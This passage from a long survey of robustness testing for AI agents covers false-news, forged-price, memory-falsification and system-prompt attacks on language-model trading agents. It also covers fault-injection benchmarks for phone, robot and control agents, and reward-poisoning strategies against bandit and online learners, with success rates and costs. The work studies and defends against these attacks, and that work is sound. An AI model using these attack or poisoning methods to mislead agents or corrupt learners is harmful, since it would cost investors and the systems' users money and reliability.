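The same text can also succeed or fail depending on what the agent was about to do. Fake indicator panels changed 91% of decisions on the ten stocks the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% on the five it was about to buy. Specific false events changed 69% of decisions on the first group and 100% on the second. Much of the gap for the panels probably arises because the scoring counts changed decisions. The panels resemble indicators that favour buying, so they give an agent that was already going to buy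 little reason to change its decision. The two groups also consist of different stocks, so other differences between the companies may have contributed.

This split concerns the agent's next decision, not the shares it already owns. In a separate test on five stocks, no attack changed the decision of an agent that already owned shares. The agent was already about to sell them, so the test doesn't show that it would resist an attack meant to stop the sale.

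The trading agent's response to a false report depends on its circumstances at the time, whereas a fixed image classifier gives the same output for an altered picture whenever it arrives. A test that starts the agent in only one situation can therefore miss an attack that works in another.

### Trading over a month

These success rates score single decisions. They don't show whether the agent recovers the next day or loses any money.

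Wang and Saxena also ran a backtest, which replays a strategy on historical prices, for six stocks over two months. The attacker controlled the agent's trades but not the prices, so the attacks did not always lose money. On starting capital of $10,000, a single false post made little difference, leaving the agent on average $30 better off than without an attack if the news was good and $125 better off if it was bad. Repeated false good news left it $1,309 better off, though most of that came from one stock that gained $4,904. Repeated false bad news left it $309 worse off.

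*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) centres its tests on a replay of recorded market prices. The agents started with $5,000 and traded a technology-heavy set of about 100 large stocks through October 2025. Each day's purchases determine the cash and shares available the next day, so a bad decision has lasting effects. An agent's trades affect its later situation only through its account, because the recorded prices don't respond to them.

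One of the agents, which they call adaptive, chooses for itself which tools to use. It produced these results:

| News the agent received | Return | Largest fall from a peak | Largest share in one stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.81% | 2.33% | 39.17% |
| Clean | 11.59% | 4.67% | 79.66% |
| False | 5.26% | 4.92% | 77.13% |

The agent's return was 6.3 percentage points lower with false news than with clean news, but only 2.6 points lower than with no news. Its maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) doubled when it got clean news instead of none, and barely rose further when the news was false. Access to news apparently made the agent place bigger bets, and false news made those bets worse.

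The other agent, called procedural, follows a fixed sequence of steps. With false news, it returned 5.83% and its largest fall was 0.99%. Yan and colleagues describe this result as close to the agent's clean baseline, but the clean runs they report elsewhere returned 0.91% and 0.99%. They report no run of this agent with clean news, so the effect of the false news on it is unknown.

*TradeTrap* covers one month and leaves out trading fees and slippage, the gap between the expected price and the price an order gets. It doesn't name the language model behind the agents and reports no repeated runs. A good deal of the drop from 11.59% to 5.26% could therefore be due to chance.

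Returns can also be a misleading measure of an attack. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked a Bitcoin trading agent over 60 days in the spring of 2023. Their attacker makes small edits to real news, such as reversing a trend or changing a figure, and keeps only versions that stay close to the original and are hard to flag as false. It then favours the kinds of edit that have already changed the agent's decisions. Of the attacks discussed here, this is the closest to a static adversarial example because it also looks for a harmful change that stays close to a real input, but unlike a static attack, it adapts during the episode.

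*AutoRedTrader* changed 16 of 60 decisions (26.67%). Part of the attack alters the agent's prompt to make it overconfident or afraid of losses, which an attacker who can only post news couldn't do. Without that part, the attack changed 14 decisions. The full attack lowered the return only from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three other attacks that Liu and colleagues adapted for comparison changed fewer decisions and raised the return to between 39.86% and 52.73%.

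### False prices, memories and accounts

Yan and colleagues also forged prices. On one day their feed showed Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, about 60% below the real prices, and the agent bought both. The next day the feed showed normal prices again, and the agent sold everything to lock in profits that didn't exist. $200 and $100 are ordinary share prices, but it would be very unusual for two of the world's largest companies to lose 60% of their value and recover within a day. A second source of prices would have exposed the forgery.

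On the third day, the agent's log listed nine Apple shares that the agent had already sold. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the agent losing track of its portfolio. But the input they list for that day includes a record indicating that some shares remained, so the error may have come from the feed.

An attacker can also falsify an agent's record of its own past. In the memory test, a program added invented trades to the file where the agent stores its positions, and the agent treated them as its own history in later sessions. The adaptive agent's return fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and its largest fall from a peak rose from 2.33% to 3.41%. The procedural agent's return fell from 0.99% to −0.17%. Unlike poisoning training data, this attack changes the agent's stored memory but not how it learns.

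In the account test, Yan and colleagues showed the agents false holdings but kept the record of trades correct. The adaptive agent's account always showed no shares of a certain stock, so the agent kept buying it. Its return rose to 9.83%, and up to 63% of its money was in a single stock. The procedural agent's account always showed shares to sell, so the agent kept selling. The simulation let it sell shares it didn't own, which loses money when prices rise. The agent lost 61% of its capital, and its largest fall from a peak was 92%.

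Yan and colleagues conclude that agents with a fixed sequence of steps are especially vulnerable to a corrupted account. Their test can't establish this, because the two agents received opposite false information that forced one to buy and the other to sell. In a rising market, the first would make money and the second would lose it, whatever their designs.

The test shows how one false value can keep doing damage in a loop. The agent acts to correct its holdings, sees the same false value, and acts again. A thermometer stuck at 17 degrees would keep a boiler on for the same reason. The false value does not need to change over time, so an attacker only has to set it once.

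Yan and colleagues also rewrote the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions from its designer, so that the agent read market signals backwards. The adaptive agent's return fell to 0.89%, and its number of trades rose from 47 to 391. The 14% success rate of planted instructions in *Fake News, Real Crashes* therefore applies to an attacker who can add text to the agent's input but can't edit its system prompt.

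### False signals among several agents

Many trading systems divide the work among several language-model agents. Analyst agents read different sources, other agents combine their reports, and a trader agent makes the decision. The findings of two studies from August and September 2026 seem to conflict on whether dividing the work this way protects the system.

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a suitable layout dampens false signals. They simulated trading in Apple shares during November 2021, with an attacker who wrote only negative social-media posts. The table shows how far the attack lowered the return when 45% of the posts the system read were false. Each figure is an average of five runs.

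| Layout | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reads everything | −5.7 points | −4.7 points |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −3.6 | −4.7 |
| Three analysts, two coordinators | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| One coordinator argues for buying, one for selling | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Three coordinators with overlapping tasks | −1.1 | −0.7 |

A single coordinator did no better than a single agent on Qwen2.5-7B, so dividing the work was not enough by itself. The layouts that made disagreement explicit did best on both models. The return didn't fall on either model when the false posts were randomly positive or negative.

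Na and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that no layout is inherently robust. They tested five assets in the first quarter of 2026, with the attacker trying to cause a sale in some runs and a purchase in others. The table shows the share of decisions that false news changed to the attacker's target action on GPT-4.1, excluding days when the system would have chosen that action anyway.

| Layout | Target: sell | Target: buy |
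|---|---|---|
| Three analysts vote | 0.7% | 44.2% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading the others | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Agents pass reports along a chain | 5.2% | 41.6% |
| One agent decides from all three reports | 5.6% | 23.6% |

Voting was the worst layout when the attacker wanted the system to buy and the best when the attacker wanted it to sell. With three voters, an attacker who controls one vote needs only one honest analyst to agree. If the other two each vote to buy one time in four, independently of each other, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. At least one honest analyst already favoured buying on 44.6% of the days that the attacker could change, which explains why voting did so badly against forced purchases. Honest analysts rarely favoured selling, so the same attack failed to force sales. When the attacker controlled two analysts,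 it forced a purchase on 68.7% of days.

Most of the disagreement between the two studies comes from their choice of attacks. Sua and colleagues tried only to make the system sell, and false news rarely caused a sale in any of Na and colleagues' layouts on GPT-4.1. Sua and colleagues also corrupted only the social-media feed, which left two analysts with uncorrupted sources. Na and colleagues additionally let an attacker insert text into the input of the risk manager, the agent that makes the final decision. That attack succeeded on more than 95% of days, and no arrangement of analysts upstream could have stopped it.

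The studies agree that several agents usually do better than one. In Na and colleagues' tests of attacks aimed at a purchase, the attacks succeeded 70.2% of the time against a single GPT-4.1 agent and 29.1% to 48.1% of the time against the four multi-agent layouts. With the larger Qwen3-235B model, the rates were 87.9% for one agent and 60.1% to 82.2% for several. A layout can therefore reduce the average damage and still fail badly against a particular attack. The benefit also depends on the model. Having analysts revise their reports helped GPT-4.1 against false news, but on Qwen3-235B it raised the success rate of attacks aimed at a sale to 29.0%, compared with 16.7% when one agent decided from all the reports.

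In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, debate between agents did not protect against false text. Wang and Saxena gave the same false text to a single agent and to three arrangements of multiple agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, and tested them on eight stocks. They compared each decision first with what the single agent would have done without the attack, and then with what the same arrangement would have done without it.

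| Arrangement | Changed from the single agent's decision | Changed from its own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| Three analysts debate for two rounds | 74.5% | 83.5% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer | 28.5% | 31.0% |
| An aggregator combines three analysts' reports | 9.0% | 9.5% |

In the debate, the analysts tended to converge on the false story, and the trader then acted on their apparent agreement. An aggregator instead gave the trader a hedged summary, which usually didn't lead to a trade. The false story still appeared in some agent's report in every run of all three arrangements, so a filter at the input would not have distinguished the arrangement that failed from the one that worked.

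### Larger and newer models

Wang and Saxena tried five of their strongest texts on five stocks and found that the success rate fell from 65.3% on GPT-4o-mini to 44.0% on the larger, more capable GPT-4o. Fake indicator panels and sources that appeared to agree never worked on GPT-4o, probably because it could compare them with the real indicators in its input. False reports of specific events still succeeded 93% of the time, since nothing in the input contradicted them.

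GPT-5, a reasoning model, did no better overall, at 45.0%. It ignored the arrest report on two of the stocks, but the fake panel misled it in 60% of runs. Reasoning can reveal contradictions in the available evidence, but it can't confirm whether a newly reported arrest took place.

In most of these tests, the false item came at the end of the news and was labelled as adversarial. Wang and Saxena also placed the same items at the top of the feed without a label, using twelve strong false reports on three stocks. The table shows how often each model changed its action.

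| Model | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is clearly not immune, although it looks immune in the labelled test. The item's position changed along with the label, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered. A real attacker would not label the item, so the unlabelled figures are closer to what an investor should expect.

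A companion study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), tested the newer models gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash. All three sold an entire position after one fake headline. They did the same after reading the forged press release that took $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. The vulnerability has therefore persisted across several generations of models.

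### Checking the source and limiting the damage

Another defence is to give the agent evidence that the attacker can't alter. Liu and colleagues gave their Bitcoin agent a summary of recent prices and of what had followed similar earlier periods. With this summary, the attack changed 11 of 60 decisions, compared with 16 without it. An agent can use price history to reject a false story about a long decline, but not to check whether an event reported an hour ago really happened.

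A filter that reads only the text can't block a false report of an arrest without also blocking a true one if both use the same words. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena therefore propose comparing defences by how many attacks still succeed at a fixed rate of false alarms on real news. The aggregator sets a demanding standard on that test, because it cut attack success to about a tenth without blocking any genuine item.

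Checking where the news came from would address the problem more directly. An agent could act only on claims that the company has signed, such as an official filing, or wait until independent outlets confirm a report. The outlets must really be independent, because an attacker can post the same story under several names. Both checks take time, and early reports of real events are often unsigned and unconfirmed. Wang and Saxena propose these checks but don't measure them. None of the 15 published trading-agent designs they reviewed in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* combines a source check with confirmation from other sources.

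A designer can also limit what the agent may do, without checking whether the feed is accurate. Wang and Saxena found that telling their GPT-4o-mini agent to trade conservatively reduced attack success from 55% to 28% across five stocks. Attack success fell to zero on the three stocks the agent would have held, but stayed at 70% on the two it was about to buy.

Limits outside the language model don't depend on how the model interprets the news. In the companion study's simulated market, one fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents, because the agents all sold at nearly the same moment. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks didn't start in any of the 300 headline runs. Automatic halts that need no call to the model, together with fixed loss limits, prevented the crashes. When bad news is true, however, these limits can stop an agent from selling in time.

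## What do injected noise, faults and delays test?

Many robustness tests inject only faults that occur without malice, such as sensor drift, dropped connections and web service errors, rather than attacks such as a forged headline written to mislead a trading agent. The tester draws the disturbance at random or fixes it in advance, without searching for the one that would hurt the particular agent most. This makes the test easier for the agent, and how much easier depends on how many inputs the disturbance affects and how long it lasts.

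### Random and chosen changes to one image

Suppose a linear classifier computes a score from an image of 84 by 84 pixels, the size of the Atari frames that Huang and colleagues attacked. Its 7,056 weights all have size w, but some are positive and some negative. A disturbance moves every pixel up or down by ε. As in the earlier example with four inputs, the worst pattern moves each pixel against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 7,056 × ε × w.

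In a random pattern, each pixel is equally likely to go up or down, so most of the effects cancel. The variances of independent changes add, so the standard deviation of the total is √7,056 × ε × w, or 84 × ε × w. The worst pattern therefore shifts the score 84 times as much as a typical random one, although both change every pixel by the same amount. With n equal weights, the ratio is √n, so it would be 2 for four inputs.

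Suppose the score lies 840 × ε × w from the decision boundary, ten times the typical random shift. Random noise would then change the answer less than once in 10²¹ tries, while an attacker could change it with 12% of the allowed change per pixel (own calculation). A tester who relied on random noise would call this classifier safe. Trained policies can show a similar gap. For example, a policy for the robot Walker2d withstood random noise but not the Robust Sarsa attack.

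### Errors that add up over time

Suppose a robot keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements, and each movement comes with an error of 1 centimetre. If each error is equally likely to point forwards or backwards, regardless of the others, the total error after 100 movements is typically about 10 centimetres. If the direction is chosen at random only once every ten movements, the total is typically about 32 centimetres. If every error points forwards, the total is 100 centimetres. Each error is 1 centimetre in all three cases, so all three fit within the same perturbation limit at each step.

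The effects of pattern and persistence multiply. If an agent adds up the image classifier's score over 100 frames, an attacker who uses the worst pattern on each frame shifts the total 840 times as much as fresh random noise typically does.

Errors build up like this only if nothing corrects them. When every thermometer reading is half a degree too low, the heating controller lets the room get half a degree too warm and no warmer. If each reading instead has its own random error of up to half a degree in either direction, more readings come out above 20 degrees as the room gets warmer than 20, so the boiler is off more often. The room is on average only about 0.09 degrees off target, and the day's return is about −130, compared with −720 for the constant error (own calculation).

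The assumption that faults occur independently is often a poor one. If each of the day's 1,440 readings had an independent 10% chance of going missing, the longest gap would usually last about three minutes (own calculation). A loose cable can also lose 10% of the readings, but in one block of 144, which in the earlier example left the room about 7 degrees too warm.

### A benchmark for control policies

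*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) specifies how long a random value lasts for every disturbance in its reinforcement learning benchmark. It also specifies where the disturbance enters, its size, any schedule by which it changes, and a random seed that makes it repeatable. A disturbance can enter through observations, actions, dynamics, rewards, timing or the scene, for example when somebody moves the goal. The table gives some of the tests for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

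| Kind | Example | How it changes during the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Random noise on every observation | New values at each step |
| Adversarial | A small change to the observation that alters the policy's action as much as possible | A new search at each step |
| Parametric | Motors at 80% of normal strength | Constant |
| Non-stationary | Motors that weaken from 100% to 80% | Gradual, over 1,000 steps |
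| Non-stationary | A sideways push on the body | A short push every 250 steps |
| Latency | Commands that take effect 8 milliseconds late | Constant |

Delayed reward matters only while an agent is learning, so Chen and colleagues apply the delay during training, releasing the accumulated reward every 4, 16, 32 or 64 steps. They then test the policy in an undisturbed environment. The total reward stays the same, but it is harder for the agent to work out which action earned it. Testers can also combine several disturbances.

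In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues trained 20 algorithms, 14 of them designed for robustness, and tested the frozen policies under 220 disturbances at four levels of severity. For gravity, the mildest level is a 10% change and the most severe is a 40% change. A random policy scores roughly 0 and a good reference policy roughly 100. Both groups did worse as the disturbances grew, and the robust algorithms' lead over the ordinary ones shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe.

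This lead is weak evidence about attacks, because 212 of the 220 disturbances only give a physical quantity such as gravity, friction or motor strength a different fixed value. An adversary opposes or redirects the agent's actions in the other eight (own count). Part of the lead comes from the ordinary algorithm on which each robust one builds. One family of methods that learn from a fixed data set beat the average ordinary algorithm by 9.8 points but beat its own base algorithm by only 2.5, and chance could explain that smaller gain. Methods that interact with the environment while they learn gained 5.5 to 6.6 points over their base algorithms. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since the two methods that train against an attacker who alters observations trained for about 5 million steps and their base algorithm for 2 million.

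In separate tests, Chen and colleagues compared the algorithms on one type of disturbance at a time. Among the methods that interact with the environment, one that trains on randomly varied physics did best under changed dynamics, as its designers intended, and also under late commands. Another, which trains against an attacker that alters its observations, did best under disturbed observations and also under disturbed actions. A tester therefore can't infer from a method's stated purpose which faults it will handle.

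When Hopper's commands took effect one or two control steps (8 or 16 milliseconds) late, the strongest algorithms lost about two thirds of their score, because a robot that reacts late while balancing falls over. Only changes to the dynamics lowered scores more. With all the disturbances combined, scores fell below half their normal level, lower than under any single disturbance.

The size of a disturbance also poorly predicted its harm. Chen and colleagues tested a policy that controls a two-armed robot from camera images and a written instruction. At the strongest levels, it kept 95% of its normal performance under changed gravity but only 33% when the images were blurred. Changing the brightness altered the images seven times as much as blurring them, by the benchmark's measure, but barely reduced performance. A test that set the same limit on pixel changes for blur and brightness would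 therefore compare a harmful amount of blur with a harmless change in brightness.

### A clock that runs while the model thinks

A language model can take many seconds to choose its next action, and most test environments stand still during that time. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone whose clock includes the model's response time. The phone has 12 apps, such as email, a calendar and a cab service, and 101 tools for using them. At each step, the agent reads any new notifications, thinks and makes one tool call. The simulator pauses while the model responds, then advances the clock by the time the model needed, so server outages don't count against the agent. If the model takes forty seconds, the clock moves forward by forty seconds, and the agent sees messages that arrived in that time only at its next step. An agent with nothing to do can call a tool that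 skips ahead to the next event.

Some of the scenarios have deadlines. In one, the agent must ask the user's colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The program that checks the run accepts an action taken between 5 seconds before the due time and 25 seconds after it.

GPT-5 with its highest reasoning setting completed 0% of these timed scenarios. When Froger and colleagues reran them with thinking taking no simulated time, it completed 34.4%, and Claude-4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Since the models and scenarios were the same in both runs, thinking time explains the difference. GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the scenarios when thinking took no time, so thinking time wasn't the only problem.

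More reasoning improved GPT-5's success rate on tasks without deadlines but lowered it on timed tasks. As the reasoning setting rose from minimal to low to high, success on tasks that need a long sequence of actions rose from 31.9% to 52.7% to 69.2%, while success on timed tasks fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to 0%. Letting GPT-5 make several tool calls at once on the low setting saved about 207 seconds per timed scenario but didn't raise its success rate.

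In such a failure, every observation can be true, and the decision can be one that would have been correct when the agent began to think. A classifier tested on pictures can't fail this way, because a picture's correct label doesn't change over time. An attacker might cause the same failure by sending an agent material that takes a long time to process, but *Gaia2* doesn't test that.

### Failing tools and irrelevant messages

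*Gaia2* also has a noisy version of 160 scenarios. Tools fail at random or change the format for calling them, and irrelevant events occur, such as spam arriving. GPT-5 on its high setting scores best under this noise, at 35.4%.

It would be wrong to compare that with GPT-5's overall score of 42.1% and conclude that noise costs seven points. The overall score averages seven groups of scenarios, including timed ones and the noisy ones themselves. The cost of noise only shows up when the same scenarios run with and without it, as Froger and colleagues did for Claude-4 Sonnet:

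| Noise | None | Low | Medium (the standard setting) | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 31.2% | 35.0% | 23.8% | 8.1% |

The higher score at the low level is probably chance. Claude-4 Sonnet scored 23.8% at the standard setting here but 27.7% in the main experiment, so differences of about four points can arise between runs. The fall at the highest level is much larger, with about three quarters of the original successes lost. Because tool failures and irrelevant events became more frequent together, the scores don't show which of them caused the fall.

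These results are for models from 2025, and Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* doesn't show whether newer models cope better with noise. In a copy from June 2026, its newest entry was dated 30 September 2025, and GPT-5 still had the best score under noise. The leaderboard describes all its scores as self-reported, and Meta had submitted all 16 entries.

### Interruptions on a phone

*Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models. Its benchmark, AnTrap, covers agents that operate an Android phone by looking at its screen and tapping. It groups ten kinds of disturbance into four layers, by where they occur in the agent's loop.

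| Layer | Disturbances | How the tester creates them |
|---|---|---|
| State | Pop-ups and alerts; parts of the screen that fail to load | Change what the screen shows |
| Thinking | An outdated view of the screen; items that aren't there | Replace one screenshot, then remove it from the agent's record |
| Action | A tap in the wrong place; the wrong type of action; an action that contradicts the agent's plan | Change the agent's command before the phone carries it out |
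| Round | A frozen screen; a jump to another app; a repeating cycle | Take over several steps in a row |

The thinking layer, the most unusual one, removes the false screenshot from the agent's record but keeps the agent's response to it. At the next step, the agent reads its mistaken conclusion without the image that led to it. This imitates an agent that has misread the screen by itself, and the agent has to doubt its own record to recover.

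Gan and colleagues designed every disturbance to leave the task solvable. Human reviewers found that 91% of the tasks were solvable with and without the disturbance and had a disturbance that could plausibly happen on a real phone. Gan and colleagues revised the rest. They then gave 236 tasks to 16 models and scored task success with and without each disturbance. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

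| Agent | Undisturbed | Pop-up or alert | Misplaced tap | Jump to another app | Loop | Average under disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 92.8 | – | 93.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2 | 64.8 | 69.9 | 63.1 | 61.9 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9 | 61.9 | 68.6 | 61.4 | 62.3 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3 | 55.1 | – | 52.5 | 51.7 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 62.7 | 59.3 | 64.4 | 58.9 | 36.9 | 56.6 |
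| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1 | 43.2 | 59.3 | 26.3 | 35.6 | 47.7 |

Every model's average score fell by 4 to 15 points, while the human average fell by less than one point. With 236 tasks, a success rate has a standard error of about 3 points (own calculation), so individual scores in the table are imprecise. Qwen's higher score with misplaced taps, for example, is probably due to chance. The scores are for Pass@3, which normally counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. A user who gives an agent one attempt would see more failures.

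Because the tasks remain solvable, success under a disturbance means the agent either recovered or never went wrong. The score doesn't distinguish between the two or measure how long recovery took. A misplaced tap often did less damage than a jump to another app or a loop, but jumps and loops last several steps and leave the agent with more to undo.

Gan and colleagues also trained agents in disturbed environments. They report that this largely fixed the problems caused by single-step disturbances to the screen or the action, but not the problems caused by those that last several steps, such as a frozen screen. To get out of a loop, an agent has to notice a pattern in its recent steps, even though each screen looks normal by itself.

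### Drifts and changed requests on a robot

An agent can sometimes detect a lasting disturbance by comparing what it commanded with what happened. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two disturbances on a simulated robot arm that does household tasks. The first added the same error of 0.1 to each of the seven numbers in every motion command. The second used seven errors drawn between −0.1 and 0.1 at the start of the episode and kept until the end. The policy alone succeeded in 9% of episodes with the first disturbance and 42% with the second. The second disturbance is random, but it acts as a constant bias within each episode, so its effects don't cancel out.

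RoboThink adds a reasoning model, Claude Opus 5.5, which compares the robot's commanded movements with its actual ones. If the hand keeps ending up too far left, the model sends the policy a correction to push right, which the policy has learned to follow. Success rose to 87% and 84%. This works because the drift is the same each time. If the error were random noise drawn anew at each step, the error on one step would not help predict the next.

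A drift that changes direction partway through an episode would be harder to correct. The reasoning model checks the robot after each of its first three short sequences of actions and then after every fourth. If the drift reversed just after a check, the old correction would push in the same direction as the new drift, and the robot would have about twice the original error until the next check (own calculation). The best time for an attacker to reverse the drift is therefore just after the robot has adapted.

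Zhang, Jin and colleagues also had the user change their mind after the robot had started, for example by asking for the milk instead of the butter. Although this involves no false observation or fault, a policy that received the corrected instruction after three sequences of actions completed the task in only 7% of episodes. It could follow the same instruction from a fresh start, but not partway through another task, because its training had not covered such situations. RoboThink has the robot retrace its movements in reverse, with the gripper open, before it starts the new task. It then completed 91% to 100% of the tasks in which the request had changed or the robot had initially misheard it. Retracing wouldn't help after an action it can't reverse, such as pouring the milk.

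Speed also matters here. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot directly, it succeeded in 78% and 84% of episodes under the two drifts, almost as often as RoboThink, but its successful episodes took a median of 2.1 minutes, compared with 55 seconds for RoboThink. With a limit of one minute per episode, it solved 1% and RoboThink solved 53%. Even RoboThink's robot stands still for about eight seconds whenever it consults the reasoning model. This pause only delays the task when nothing else on the table moves, but beside a conveyor belt or a person it could cause the same missed deadlines as in *Gaia2*.

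### Are random faults adversarial?

Most of these tests aren't adversarial under the definition of an attacker, because nobody chose the disturbance to do harm. The distinction matters because, as the calculation for the 84 by 84 image shows, an agent can survive any realistic amount of noise and still fail under a chosen change of the same size. A sceptic can add that worst-case tests make random ones redundant, since an agent that copes with the most harmful delay of up to 50 milliseconds also copes with a random delay in that range.

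That is true of a perfect search over the same disturbances, but attack programs find only some of the harmful cases. Most of them search among small changes to observations, so they miss tool errors, frozen screens and slow responses. *Gaia2* and AnTrap found large losses from these faults without searching for the worst case, so the worst-case losses must be at least as large.

Random faults also test whether an agent can recover. If one tool call fails and everything then works normally, the tester can see whether the agent tries again, finds another way or gives up. When an attacker alters every observation, the agent never gets an accurate one that would let it recover, so the test measures only how far the agent's return falls.

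Testers can also base random faults on measurements. Chen and colleagues found in logs from the real two-armed robot that commands took effect 83 milliseconds late, and they placed this delay at the second of their four levels. Tests with realistic fault rates can estimate how often the agent will fail in ordinary use, which a worst-case score can't do. For example, after 300 independent episodes without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of episodes fail. This estimate doesn't apply when an attacker can deliberately cause a fault that would otherwise occur one time in a million.

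An attacker can cause many of these faults without access to the model, by jamming a signal, overloading a server or triggering a pop-up. A tester can therefore make a fault test adversarial by keeping the same fault and searching for the times when it does harm. For example, a pop-up that is harmless on the home screen might appear where the agent is about to tap "cancel", so that the tap registers as consent. If any of ten kinds of fault can occur at any step of a 40-step task, there are only 400 single-fault versions, so a tester can try them all.

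## What happens when the agent learns from the stream?

The attacks and faults described so far mostly hit policies that had finished learning. Such a policy, like a fixed image classifier, is unchanged once the interference stops. But if the heating controller retunes itself every night from the day's log, a forged log changes its rule, and it may heat the room badly for weeks after the attacker has gone.

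Poisoning can change an agent's estimates of each action's value, the weights of a model that updates on every new item, or the text in a language-model agent's memory. How long the harm lasts depends on which of these the attacker changes and whether later data can correct the change.

### Learning which option pays more

The simplest case of learning from rewards is the bandit problem. In each round, the learner picks one of several options and receives a reward that varies around that option's fixed average. It never sees what rewards the other options would have given. A news site can use a bandit algorithm to choose which article to show, with clicks as rewards.

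A common algorithm usually picks the option with the highest average reward so far, but occasionally picks one at random in case its averages are wrong. It makes fewer random picks as it collects more data.

Suppose two options pay 0.6 and 0.4 on average, and in round t the learner picks at random with probability min(1, 10/t). An attacker subtracts 0.3 from every payment of the better option. That option now seems to pay 0.3, so the learner settles on the worse one and tries the better one only through random picks. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring the luck of the first few payments, the totals are as follows (own calculation):

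- The learner makes 10 + 10 · (1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/10,000), or about 79, random picks. Half of them, about 39, land on the better option.
- The attacker alters payments by 39 × 0.3, or about 12 units in total.
- The learner loses 0.2 in each of the other 9,961 rounds, or about 1,990 in total, compared with always picking the better option. Without the attack, it would lose about 8.

If the game lasts 100,000 rounds, the attacker's total rises only from 12 to 15, while the learner's loss grows tenfold. The attacker alters a payment only when the learner tries the better option, and the number of such tries grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Raising the worse option's payments instead would make the attacker's total much larger, because the attacker would have to alter the payment in nearly every round.

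Subtracting a constant works only if the constant exceeds the true gap between the options, here 0.2, which a real attacker may not know. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that doesn't require knowing the gap. Whenever the learner tries an option other than the attacker's target, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's average below the target's by a safety margin. The margin allows for random error and shrinks as the data accumulate.

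They prove that the total alteration still grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, both for the algorithm above and for UCB (upper confidence bound), which favours options it has rarely tried. In a simulation with a gap of 0.1, the first algorithm picked the worse option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) later introduced an attack on UCB whose total alteration grows only with the square root of that logarithm.

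These results assume no limit on how much the attacker can change a single reward. Against UCB, Jun and colleagues' attacker makes a large reduction near the beginning and needs to change little afterwards. A reduction that large isn't possible when the reward is a click, which is either 0 or 1, and they left such cases to later work.

### After the attacker leaves

If the attacker in the example stops after round 10,000, the learner still has a record of 39 payments from the better option, averaging 0.3. About 20 unaltered payments of 0.6 would raise that average above 0.4, but the learner now picks the option only at random, less than once in 2,000 rounds. It recovers only around round 510,000, after losing about 100,000 more units, fifty times its loss during the attack. If it had deleted all its data at round 10,000 and started again, it would have lost about 12 units over the same period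 (own calculation).

Honest data could correct the learner quickly, but its false estimate keeps it from collecting them.

### A model that updates on every item

The attacker needs to plan further ahead when each item changes a model only slightly. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treats this as a control problem, in which the attacker steers the model by altering items in the stream. The attacker knows the current model and how it updates, but not which items will come next. The paper scores each step by combining the model's distance from the attacker's target with the size of the alteration, and the attacker tries to keep the discounted sum of these scores low.

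In one experiment, the learner receives numbers from two overlapping clusters centred on −1 and +1 and tries to locate the centres. It starts with guesses of −2 and +2, and the attacker wants it to end at −3 and +3. Each number moves a guess by at most 1% of the distance between them. A greedy attacker, who considers only the current step, therefore sees little benefit in making a large change to a number. But the next step starts from the shifted guess, so a large change early on continues to help the attacker in later steps.

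Over 500 steps, the attacker's total cost was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 with the greedy attack. Planning 100 steps ahead reduced it to 1,265, close to the 1,256 achieved by an attacker who knew the whole stream in advance. On several real data sets, planning attackers had higher costs than the greedy one for about the first 50 steps and much lower costs later, so a tester who stopped early would have wrongly ranked the greedy attack as better.

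Planning this way would be too slow for most streams, however. On the real data, the planner was allowed up to 24 hours of computing for 300 steps, or nearly five minutes per step. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard also trained an attacker in advance by reinforcement learning. It did almost as well on most of the data sets and needed no planning during the attack.

### False rewards in a task with several steps

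In a bandit problem, a false payment affects the estimate for one option. In a task with several steps, it also affects the estimates for the actions that lead there. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table of values Q(s, a) and updates one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + δ + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the true reward, δ is the attacker's change to it, and α is the learning rate. The last term carries value back from the next state s′, so the effect of a false reward in one state gradually spreads to earlier ones.

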